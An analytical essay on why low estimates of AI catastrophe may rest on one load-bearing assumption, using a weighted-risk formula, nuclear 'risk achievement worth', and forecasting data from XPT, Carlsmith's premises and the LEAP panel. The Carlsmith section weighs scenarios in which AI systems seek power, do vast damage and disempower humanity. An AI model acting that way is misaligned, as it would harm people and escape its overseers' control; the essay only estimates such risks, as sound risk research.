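# Low estimates of AI catastrophe that depend on a single assumption

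## Low estimates of AI catastrophe and the assumption they may rest on

Estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe differ by several orders of magnitude. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, Rose Hadshar lists estimates ranging from a 0.0005% chance of human extinction by 2120 to a 10% chance of an "existential catastrophe" by the same year. Differences in definition explain only part of the spread.

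Forecasters can arrive at the same low estimate in two different ways. One forecaster may think that each way AI could cause a catastrophe is unlikely for its own reasons. Another may think that several of them would be dangerous, but expect a single condition, such as slow technical progress or institutions that adapt in time, to prevent them all.

Suppose that two people each put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at about 0.6%. Person A is nearly certain that AI powerful enough to be dangerous will not arrive in that time, but would put the risk at 10% if it did. Person B thinks such AI has a 50% chance of arriving but expects people to cope with it, and so would put the risk at only about 1% if it arrived. A and B would give the same answer on a questionnaire that asked only for the overall probability. However, a year of unexpectedly fast AI progress could multiply A's estimate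 several times while barely changing B's.

### Routes and defeaters

A route is a distinct way AI could cause a catastrophe: people lose control of AI systems, somebody uses them to make a weapon, or they help start or escalate a war. A defeater is a condition that would stop a route from ending in catastrophe. Some defeaters stop only one route. Tight control over the sale of synthetic DNA, for example, might stop a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen but would not prevent a war. A common-mode defeater is one that would stop all or nearly all routes.

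Fire protection offers an everyday comparison. A fire in an office building can start from a pan on a stove, a faulty cable or a cigarette in a waste bin. A circuit breaker protects only against the faulty cable, whereas a sprinkler system works against all three. Sprinklers are also reliable. In *US Experience with Sprinklers*, a summary for the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), Ahrens (2022) reported that from 2015 to 2019 they operated in 92% of the fires large enough to activate them, and controlled the fire in 96% of those cases. When they failed to operate, the most common reason was that the system had been switched off before the fire. According to Bieber's *NFPA sprinkler statistics*, this accounted for 61% of failures to operate from 2017 to 2021, while damaged components and lack of maintenance accounted for 9% each. About 8% of systems failed to operate in those years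 too, so the sprinklers were off in roughly one in twenty fires that were large enough to activate them.

With the system off, the building has no sprinkler protection against the pan, the cable or the cigarette, however many sprinkler heads it has. Engineers call this common cause failure, in which several components fail together because of something they share. *Common cause failures*, a short textbook chapter from the University of Idaho, says that it undoes the benefit of redundancy by creating a single point of failure, and that a reliability model that ignores it can dangerously underestimate risk. After a review of events from 1980 to 1995, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told reactor operators that such failures can be a major cause of breakdown in highly redundant systems.

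Working fire sprinklers still leave some risk. Ahrens notes that a person whose clothing catches fire may be fatally injured before the sprinklers activate. A defeater for AI risk can also be incomplete, so a forecaster who believes in one still needs to estimate the risk that remains if it holds.

Conditions differ in how many routes to catastrophe they rule out, so each has to be checked separately. If AI never becomes very capable within the period in question, that rules out nearly every route. If AI systems reliably do what their users intend, that rules out the main route to losing control of them, but users who intend harm can also use them reliably. Someone whose low total estimate relies on AI systems doing what users intend therefore also needs a reason to expect little misuse.

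### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

In the forecasting studies, a catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which would be more than 800 million people out of a world population of eight billion. Extinction in these studies includes a fall in the human population to below 5,000. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Hadshar points out that this is strictly broader than the studies' definition of extinction.

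An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone quickly. A permanent dictatorship enforced by AI could qualify under Ord's definition even with billions of people alive. A war that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe in the forecasters' sense, but not an existential one if civilization recovered. Comparing one person's estimate for extinction with another's for catastrophe can therefore create a false disagreement or hide a real one. The distinction also matters when looking for a defeater, because some reasons for confidence apply to only one outcome. For example, the belief that remote populations would survive almost anything is a good reason to think extinction unlikely, but it gives little reason to think that fewer than 800 million people would die.

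### Who gives low estimates

Many superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts mostly on geopolitics and economics, give low estimates of AI catastrophe. In their largest tournament on the subject, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, against 3% for specialists in AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially move either group. The superforecasters' written rationales suggest that they rely on two doubts: whether sufficiently advanced AI will arrive in time, and whether it would have any workable means of killing so many people.

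In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the view that AI is a "normal technology." Their argument relies on AI coming into use slowly across organizations and the economy, and on people and organizations keeping control of it as it spreads. They say they have not tried to quantify probabilities, so readers are inferring any low number from their argument.

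People who believe in alignment by default expect ordinary training methods to produce AI systems that do what people intend, without a major breakthrough.

Each of these positions includes at least one assumption that, if false, might undermine several of its reasons for a low estimate at once. But the estimate may not depend on that assumption. For example, a superforecaster may expect slow progress and also believe that fast progress would be safe, in which case the expectation of slow progress contributes little to the low estimate.

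### Measuring the dependence

Three numbers are enough to measure how far an estimate depends on a defeater. Let *s* be the probability that the defeater holds, *a* the risk of catastrophe if it holds, and *b* the risk if it fails. The overall estimate *P* is the average of the two risks, each weighted by the probability of its case:

P = s·a + (1 − s)·b

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied the same identity to safety reports. They argued that when a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that figure is the probability given that the report's argument is sound. They supposed a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. Together these add a risk of one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure and makes up almost all of the new total. *Judicial Review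 of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) likewise argues that the upper limit on the risk from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, is mostly the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

In those cases the condition is the soundness of an argument. For an AI forecast it is usually a state of the world, such as "no artificial general intelligence before 2070", where artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work. The arithmetic is the same, and so is the mistake to avoid. A forecaster who feels sure of the defeater and reports only *a* has left out the second term. If *a* is 0.1% and *b* is 10%, a 5% doubt about the defeater raises the estimate about sixfold, from 0.1% to 0.595%.

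The effect of losing confidence follows directly. Put *s* − 0.1 in place of *s*, and the estimate becomes

(s − 0.1)·a + (1 − s + 0.1)·b = P + 0.1·(b − a)

Each time confidence in the defeater drops by ten percentage points, the estimate thus rises by 0.1·(*b* − *a*). The relation is linear, so a drop from 95% to 85% adds as much as a drop from 30% to 20%.

The failure multiplier, *b*/*P*, is the ratio of the risk if the defeater fails to the overall estimate. If it is near 1, losing the defeater would barely change the estimate. If it is much larger, the defeater is a load-bearing premise, meaning that its failure would multiply the estimate several times.

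Nuclear engineers have long used the same ratio. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) called it risk achievement worth and recommended it for finding the reactor safety features whose reliability most needs protecting. To compute it, an engineer assumes that one feature has failed, recalculates the risk of the whole plant and divides the result by the present risk. The paper paired it with risk reduction worth, which measures how much the risk would fall if the feature worked perfectly. In the notation above, this second ratio is *P*/*a*.

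### The two people worked out

Person A is 95% confident in the defeater, so the two terms of the formula are 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.095% and 0.05 × 10% = 0.5%, which add up to 0.595%. Person B is 50% confident in it, so the terms are 0.5 × 0.1% = 0.05% and 0.5 × 1.09% = 0.545%, which also add up to 0.595%.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the defeater holds (*s*) | 95% | 50% |
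| Risk if it holds (*a*) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Risk if it fails (*b*) | 10% | 1.09% |
| Overall estimate (*P*) | 0.595% | 0.595% |
| Failure multiplier (*b*/*P*) | 16.8 | 1.8 |
| Added by each 10-point loss of confidence | 0.99 points | 0.099 points |
| Estimate after a 25-point loss of confidence | 3.07% | 0.84% |

If the defeater fails outright, A's estimate rises to 10% and B's to 1.09%. A's estimate is also sensitive to much smaller changes. If A's confidence in the defeater falls by five points, to 90%, A's estimate rises to 1.09%, which B reaches only if the defeater fails outright. If A's confidence falls to 70%, where A still thinks the defeater more likely than not to hold, the estimate becomes 0.07% + 3% = 3.07%, five times the original.

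A and B differ in the conditional risk they assign, which is the probability of catastrophe given that the defeater fails. Forecasters have to be asked for this probability because their total estimates don't reveal it. Asking how far good news would lower the estimate doesn't reveal it either, since both A and B would drop to 0.1% if they became certain that the defeater holds, so their risk reduction worth is the same, 5.95. A scoring rule that rewards forecasters for their stated probability of catastrophe would also give A and B the same score whatever happened.

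A large failure multiplier requires high confidence in the defeater. Because *s*·*a* cannot be negative, *P* is at least (1 − *s*)·*b*, so the multiplier cannot exceed 1/(1 − *s*). That limit is 2 for a person who gives the defeater even odds and 20 for a person who is 95% confident in it. By the same inequality, the total *P* and the risk given failure *b* set a minimum for that confidence, 1 − *P*/*b*. Somebody who knew only A's total of 0.595% and A's 10% risk given failure could work out that A is at least 94% confident in the defeater. This is useful with surveys, which often ask only for a total and one conditional estimate.

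### Limits of the multiplier

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed out in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the head of the US nuclear regulator, that analysts usually compute such ratios for one component at a time, although a group of components can matter even when no single component does. Likewise, if a forecaster's reasons for a low estimate tend to fail together, the multiplier may be modest for each reason but large for all of them combined.

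The committee was also concerned that an incomplete risk assessment distorts every importance measure derived from it. Forecasts of AI risk are very incomplete by the standards of nuclear plant assessments. The normal-technology essay, for instance, explicitly leaves out military AI. A defeater can appear to block every route to catastrophe only because the forecaster has not considered a route that it leaves open.

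Thresholds are also partly arbitrary. One rule the committee describes uses a risk achievement worth above 2 as part of its test for high significance. Other applications use different numbers, and the committee knew of no established relation between these choices and the risk of damage to a reactor core. A threshold of 2 would happen to fall between A and B. With a multiplier of 2.5, it would be fair to say only that the estimate depends on the defeater to some extent.

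The formula also leaves out a difference between a plant and a forecast. An engineer who computes risk achievement worth sets one component to "failed" and normally leaves the rest of the model alone. A forecaster who imagines that AGI has arrived by 2070 probably imagines other changes too, such as more corporate spending on AI, less time for governments to prepare, and perhaps faster safety research. The forecaster's *b* includes the effects of all these changes, so it is the right estimate to adopt on learning that the defeater has failed, but it does not isolate the harm that the failure itself would cause.

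*b* is usually the least certain of the three numbers. Ord and colleagues say that the probability of disaster given a failed argument is generally even harder to evaluate than the probability that the argument fails. If the true value of *b* were 30% rather than A's 10%, the total would be about 1.6%; if it were 2%, the total would be about 0.2%.

### Fragile estimates and wrong ones

An estimate is fragile when the failure of one premise would change it several times over. It is wrong when the evidence does not support it. An estimate can have either property without the other, and fragility may not be a fault at all. A's 0.595% is fragile, but it is correct if the evidence justifies both A's 95% confidence in the defeater and A's two conditional risks. B's identical figure is much less fragile and could still be badly wrong. Suppose B has misjudged how well people would cope, and the evidence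 supports a risk of 20% if the defeater fails. B should then have said about 10%. B's low multiplier would not reveal this error, because it was computed from the mistaken number.

Depending on a single premise is reasonable if the premise is well supported. An astronomer who calculates the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth depends completely on the theory of gravity, and nobody would ask for a second estimate in case that theory is wrong. The owner of a warehouse with sprinklers also depends on one valve. That is reasonable too if an electrical monitor reports whenever the system is off, which Bieber says is standard for systems built to the German VdS rules.

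The question is then whether the premise deserves the confidence that the estimate requires. Ord and colleagues treat an argument as sound if its background theory is adequate, the model drawn from that theory is adequate, and the calculation is correct. The chance that the whole argument holds is the product of the probabilities of these three conditions. For slow diffusion, the theory might be that general-purpose technologies take decades to change an economy. The model would be that AI will follow the same course, and the calculation would turn that into a probability. Confidence of 95% in the whole argument then requires an average of about 98.3% in each part, which is high for a generalization from a handful of past technologies. An independent second argument for the same conclusion would help, since both would have to fail before the conclusion lost its support.

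Doubt about the premise raises an extremely low estimate because, as Ord and colleagues note, almost any alternative estimate would be higher. The same doubt lowers a very high estimate and makes little difference to a moderate one. In their example, allowing for error moves an estimate of 10% only to 10.001%, but doubles an estimate of 0.001% to 0.002%.

It is harder to decide how large the allowance should be. The same paper cites a modeled retraction rate of between 0.1% and 1% for biomedical articles, if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. It also cites a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Most were rounding or transcription errors, and few would have overturned a conclusion. But they occurred in reviewed work on questions that researchers can check. A premise about how fast AI will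 advance by 2100, or how well governments will respond to it, has not been tested in this way, so A's 5% allowance for being wrong about it is not obviously generous.

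## Whether low forecasts come from slow timelines or from low risk once powerful AI exists

The XPT offers some of the best data on whether low forecasters resemble person A, who doubts that powerful AI will arrive in time, or person B, who expects people to cope with it. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Hadshar reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also counts 88 superforecasters who answered the questions on AI risk, so the 80 and 89 appear to be reversed. About 30 of the experts who answered those questions were AI specialists.

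### How the tournament worked

Participants first forecast alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organizers then grouped superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and later merged the groups so that the two kinds of forecaster could argue with each other. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

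Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster. For questions that looked beyond 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants give their own forecasts and also predict the other participants' forecasts. Those who predict the others best score highest. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), who proposed the method, randomly assigned some forecasters to it. These forecasters were as accurate as those scored against real outcomes, and more accurate than a control group with neither incentive.

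It is unclear whether this result carries over to forecasts for the end of the century. In the XPT, the fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the best fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24%. Both are well below the medians of the full groups, which might be a reason to trust the lower numbers. However, Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another. Superforecasters were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' forecasts.

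The superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%, and the AI experts' was 12%, or 5.6 times as high. For extinction, the figures were 0.38% and 3%, a 7.9-fold difference. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure suggests that superforecasters expected about 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, and AI experts about 25%. Because these shares are close, the groups mostly disagree about whether AI would kill hundreds of millions of people at all. The survival of remote populations, which several teams cited, explains little of the disagreement.

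### Conditional forecasts after the tournament

The institute asked about risk given the arrival of AGI in a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, not in the tournament itself. The survey had no rewards for accuracy and no group discussion. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labor, or AI that transforms the world to a comparable degree. The table gives the medians for 78 superforecasters and for 21 to 23 AI experts. The unconditional figures are lower than those above because they cover only the people who also answered the survey.

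| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Probability of AGI by 2070, implied by the first two rows | 22.5% | 33% |
| Probability of AGI by 2070, stated directly | 13% | 20% |

### Splitting the gap

The formula for the overall estimate *P* can also split the gap between the groups. The defeater here is "no AGI by 2070". If the risk without AGI by then is close to zero, the total is about the probability of AGI by 2070 multiplied by the risk given AGI. Dividing the total by the risk given AGI gives an implied probability of AGI of 0.225/1 = 22.5% for superforecasters and 2/6 = 33% for AI experts.

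The experts' total risk estimate is 8.9 times the superforecasters'. Their implied probability of AGI is 1.5 times as high, and their estimate of the risk once AGI exists is six times as high. Because these two factors multiply to produce the gap, I compare their shares using logarithms. By this measure, conditional risk accounts for about four fifths of the gap (log 6 / log 8.9 = 0.82) and timelines for about one fifth.

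The superforecasters' low estimate comes more from the low risk they assign once powerful AI exists than from their slower timelines. Their estimate would rise from 0.225% to 0.33% if they adopted only the experts' timelines, and to 1.35% if they adopted only the experts' conditional risk.

The superforecasters' failure multiplier is 4.4, so their low estimate depends heavily on the absence of AGI. But a median superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would still put the risk of extinction by 2100 at only 1%, half of the 2% that the experts give without assuming AGI. The median superforecaster's estimate therefore has some of person A's sensitivity to timelines, but it lacks the 10% conditional risk that made A's estimate so fragile.

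The gap in conditional risk between superforecasters and experts narrows with time. By 2200, the superforecasters' figure is 3% and the experts' is 7%, a factor of 2.3. Extending the forecast from 2100 to 2200 triples the superforecasters' figure but barely changes the experts'. Some of what the calculation counts as low conditional risk may therefore be another belief about timing, that AGI would take more than a few decades to cause a catastrophe.

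### Checking the split against other answers

Hadshar's companion post on timelines reports the probabilities of AGI that the groups stated directly. These are lower than the implied probabilities, but the ratio between the groups is almost the same (20/13, or 1.5). The difference may mean that forecasters also see some risk if there is no AGI by 2070, for example because it could arrive in 2080. With the stated probabilities, the full formula puts the risk without AGI by 2070 at about 0.11% for superforecasters and 1% for experts. On these figures, timelines account for only about a tenth of the gap.

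A question from the tournament itself supports a similar conclusion. About 30 superforecasters estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Their median probability that he would do so by 2100 was 75%, compared with 87% for the five AI experts who answered. A forecaster who thinks AGI is 75% likely by 2100 and extinction from AI is 0.38% likely cannot be relying mainly on AGI failing to arrive, because even if all of that risk came from AGI, the risk given AGI would be only about 0.5%.

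If powerful AI is instead defined by a surge in economic growth, timelines matter at least as much as conditional risk. The survey also included a question about transformative AI, defined as world output rising more than 15% above its previous peak in a single year. Superforecasters gave this a 3.8% chance by 2070 and AI experts 15%, a fourfold difference. Their estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100, conditional on such growth, were 1% and 3%, a threefold difference. However, multiplying each group's two estimates gives only about a fifth of its total estimate, so most of the risk they forecast does not seem to depend on such rapid growth.

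Their timelines also depend on the method used to obtain them. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* enters the superforecasters' own forecasts of inputs such as spending and algorithmic progress into a model by Epoch, a research organization. The model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, about 14 times the superforecasters' direct answer. It gives 65% with the experts' forecasts, so the two groups' timelines are close when the model combines their assumptions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, a later report by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Correcting for this would shorten their timelines, but it could not raise their median risk estimate above 1% given their own conditional answers.

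"Four fifths" is best read as "most", because multiplying medians gives only an approximate result and these samples are small. Leaving out the ten superforecasters who skipped the survey lowered the group's median for extinction from 0.38% to 0.225%, and leaving out eight experts lowered theirs from 3% to 2%.

A later study with different participants supports that reading. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described it in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024). The study brought together people skeptical of AI risk and people concerned about it. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will surpass human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. Yet the skeptics put the risk by 2100 at 0.1%, while the concerned group put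 it at 25%. Karger cautioned that the two groups may have imagined quite different systems when they answered the question about capability.

### What the conditional question left out

In the tournament, the institute asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In the survey, it asked participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070 and then give "the probability of human extinction" by 2100 or 2200. The survey question did not specify a cause or define extinction. Hadshar writes that superforecasters more than quadruple their forecasts given AGI, but this compares extinction from AI with extinction from any cause.

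The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median probability of extinction by 2100 from any cause is 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts of all kinds. The medians conditional on AGI's arrival are the same. Taken literally, these results suggest that learning of AGI's arrival would not change either group's view of the total risk of extinction. Superforecasters are unlikely to have meant this, since AI was by far the largest single risk in their forecasts of extinction. They may have read the question as being about AI, repeated their earlier total, or entered a round number.

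One can roughly correct for extinction risk from other causes. The superforecasters' medians for nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 0.09%. If that is the risk from other causes, about 0.9% is left for AI given AGI. Alternatively, subtracting their 0.38% for AI from their 1% total puts the other causes at 0.62%, which leaves only 0.38% for AI given AGI. The two results differ because medians do not add up exactly. The failure multiplier is then between 1.7 and 4, lower than the 4.4 calculated above, which strengthens the conclusion that superforecasters would put the risk at or below 1% even if they were certain of AGI.

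### Measuring very small probabilities

The format of a question can change people's estimates far more than the arrival of AGI does in this survey. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2% when they answered in percentages. In a follow-up, it showed respondents from the same sample the known odds of other events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from AI was then 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

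The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it is unclear which caused the effect. The test also included no superforecasters or AI experts. In a comment below the announcement, an employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would still be a factor of 600.

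In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute describes a more general problem, which is that people tend to treat very small probabilities as zero until someone asks about them, and then give them too much weight. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains." There is some evidence that precision is still worthwhile. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that in his research, using precise numbers improved forecasters' accuracy most when the probabilities were very small. But his example was the difference between 5% and 2%, both far above 0.225%.

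These problems affect the size of the forecasts more than the split between slow timelines and low risk once powerful AI exists. If a format raised or lowered every answer by the same factor, the ratios between answers would not change. If people exaggerate tiny probabilities more than moderate ones, the superforecasters' 0.225% is more inflated than their 1%. Their true implied probability of AGI would then be below 22.5%, which would fit the 13% they stated directly.

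Rounding is a more serious problem for the calculation. Superforecasters gave the same median risks for AGI and for transformative AI, 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, although they thought AGI was more than three times as likely as transformative AI. Many of them may have chosen a small whole number. If their median for 2100 would have been 2% instead of 1% after more careful thought, conditional risk and timelines would each account for half of the gap between the groups.

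### Carlsmith's six premises

Another set of forecasts breaks the risk into more steps. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report that divides the case for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on all the earlier ones. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters for the probability of each premise. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* compares their final medians, from May 2023, with his own estimates.

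| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power become feasible to build | 65% | 80% | 0.8 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 58% | 0.7 |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do very large damage, for example over $1 trillion | 65% | 25% | 2.6 |
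| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% | 25 |

Slow timelines contribute almost nothing to the low product of the superforecasters' premise probabilities. The superforecasters think the necessary systems are more likely to be feasible by 2070 than Carlsmith does, and raising that probability to 100% would multiply their product by only 1.25. They are also more pessimistic than he is about alignment. The product of their first three probabilities is 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%.

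The fifth premise lowers their product most, by a factor of 20, and is where they differ most from Carlsmith. They think people will almost certainly stop AI systems from taking over, even if those systems have already sought power and done enormous damage. Some XPT teams expected something similar. One wrote that the armed forces of several countries would try to stop an AI while it was still gaining control of mines, chip supplies and robot factories. This reasoning resembles person B's reason for a low estimate, and it applies only to loss of control, because Carlsmith's premises do not cover people who deliberately use AI to kill, or wars between states that use it.

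Carlsmith made the individual forecasts public, and they include close counterparts of A and B. Two superforecasters each put the overall risk at 0.1%, but one gave a 5% chance that the necessary systems would be feasible by 2070 and the other gave 90%. If both became certain that the systems would be feasible by then, the first person's risk estimate would rise to 2% and the second person's to 0.11%.

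Among the 21 superforecasters in the first round, all five who gave the first premise, about timelines, a probability of 20% or less put the overall risk at 0.5% or lower. Of the six who gave it 90% or more, three still put the overall risk at 0.1% or 0.2%, two put it at 7.7% and 15%, and one answered "20% or around 0%". Doubt about timelines was therefore enough for a low estimate in this group, but several people gave low estimates without that doubt.

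Individual answers are useful here because the medians are inconsistent. In the first round, when the superforecasters worked alone, their median estimates for the premises multiplied to about 0.9%, but their median direct estimate of the overall risk was 0.3%. After they discussed the questions and others joined them, the product fell to about 0.2% and the direct median rose to 1%.

Part of the discrepancy may come from what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. People who estimate the probability of each premise in a long chain may fail to imagine that all the earlier ones have come true, or may hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, so the product is too low. Good Judgment's survey asked the superforecasters whether this had happened to them. The fallacy could explain why the final product is below the direct estimate, but not why the product was above it in the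 first round.

Good Judgment also asked its superforecasters about AGI separately, and they gave it a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, about three times the 13% in the XPT survey. If AGI did arrive by then, they saw a 6% chance that humanity would lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe by 2200. That is twice the XPT superforecasters' 3%, but the 6% includes outcomes in which people survive with a drastically reduced future.

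Carlsmith lowered his estimate slightly. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already expected many thoughtful people to be less worried than he was. He was especially reluctant to defer on the sixth premise, which he regards as largely a question of ethics. Still, he acknowledged that higher numbers would have made him more confident in his view, so the lower numbers had to count against it to some degree.

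## What forecasters predict when told to assume rapid progress

In the follow-up to the XPT, forecasters assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, so they could still imagine decades of preparation. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute set a stricter condition, that AI would at least match the best humans by 2030.

The institute put this condition to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it has surveyed about once a month since June 2025. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's 2025 announcement, the panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, AI industry workers and AI policy specialists. The ninth survey ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

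### Two scenarios for 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes AI in 2030 as a capable assistant to human workers if progress is slow, and as matching or surpassing the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks if progress is rapid.

The panel's first survey, in 2025, used the same scenario names and described the scenarios in more detail. Slow progress meant AI that could review a scientific literature as well as a capable PhD student and do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Laboratories run by people would still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. Rapid progress meant AI that could do years of research in days or weeks, outcompete any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer on its own. These scenarios covered only what AI could do, because regulation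 or slow adoption might keep people from using it.

The table gives the median probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The forecasts that assume no scenario come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article about the survey.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
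| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no scenario assumed | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

Insider.gr also reports that both groups' probabilities roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress. The experts' probability for 2100 exactly doubled, but their probability for 2030 more than tripled. If the superforecasters' probability for 2100 also doubled, it rose to about 5%.

The institute describes the increase as roughly fivefold because it compares rapid progress with slow progress. Someone who now estimates 5% and then learns that progress is rapid should only double that estimate, since the 5% already accounts for the chance of rapid progress.

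### How much of the estimate depends on slow progress

If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the formula for the overall estimate would give the following results for 2100, using the experts' medians of 2% and 10%.

| Probability of rapid progress | Overall estimate | Failure multiplier | Share of the estimate from the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 4.2 | 21% |
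| 10% | 2.8% | 3.6 | 36% |
| 25% | 4% | 2.5 | 63% |
| 50% | 6% | 1.7 | 83% |
| 75% | 8% | 1.3 | 94% |

Each ten-point rise in the probability of rapid progress adds 0.8 points to the overall risk. The multiplier cannot exceed 5, however confident the forecaster is of slow progress, because a 2% risk remains. Person A's multiplier was 16.8.

The experts' actual estimate of 5% for 2100 gives a multiplier of 2. That estimate would fall to 2% if they became certain of slow progress, so three of the five percentage points come from the chance of faster progress. In the two-scenario model, an estimate of 5% corresponds to a 37.5% probability of rapid progress. The same calculation gives about 25% for the 2050 forecasts and 24% for the 2030 ones. The probability for 2100 may be higher because the model leaves out worlds with moderate progress, which could be nearly as safe as the slow world in 2030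 but much less safe by 2100.

### The disputed probability of rapid progress

LEAP panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute first reported these figures as the chances experts gave each scenario, and a reader objected in the comments below *Introducing LEAP* that they were not probabilities of the scenarios.

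The share of the panel that a forecaster expects to choose "rapid" can differ greatly from the probability she gives to rapid progress. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 12% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. She would then predict that about 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" (0.12 × 80% + 0.88 × 15%). The reader compared confusing the two to treating a candidate's predicted share of the vote as the chance of winning.

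The institute corrected both the report and the announcement, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers asked about the panel's verdict in 2030 because they can check that prediction, whereas people may never agree on which scenario came true. But some panelists probably misread the question as a simpler one, so the 23% is hard to interpret even when described correctly.

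The same reader also objected that the slow scenario was too advanced to be the lowest option. It included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, though slowly and with some human help. One of the researchers replied that "best matching" allowed for worlds with less progress than the slow scenario, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. That answers the objection when panelists are asked which scenario fits best. In the ninth survey, however, they had to assume slow progress and then estimate the risk, so the 2% applies to a world where AI has become quite useful. A forecaster who expects AI to stall near its present level could reasonably give a lower estimate.

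There is little other evidence on the probability of rapid progress. Klement's investment newsletter *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarizes a 2026 study by Ezra Karger and others that used three scenarios for 2030. Superforecasters leaned more towards slow progress than the AI specialists did, but opinions within each group varied widely. The correction matters less for the multiplier of 2, which comes from the experts' own estimates with and without the assumption and doesn't require a separate estimate of that probability.

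### Why the slow scenario still carries a 2% risk

Even if progress is slow until 2030, AI could become much more capable in the seventy years before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth survey, in which the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% probability that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does come, the experts' median year is 2050.

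The experts' forecasts for the slow scenario fit that timing. They imply a risk of about 0.02% a year until 2030, 0.05% a year between 2030 and 2050, and 0.02% a year after that. These rates come from rounded medians, so only the general pattern means much.

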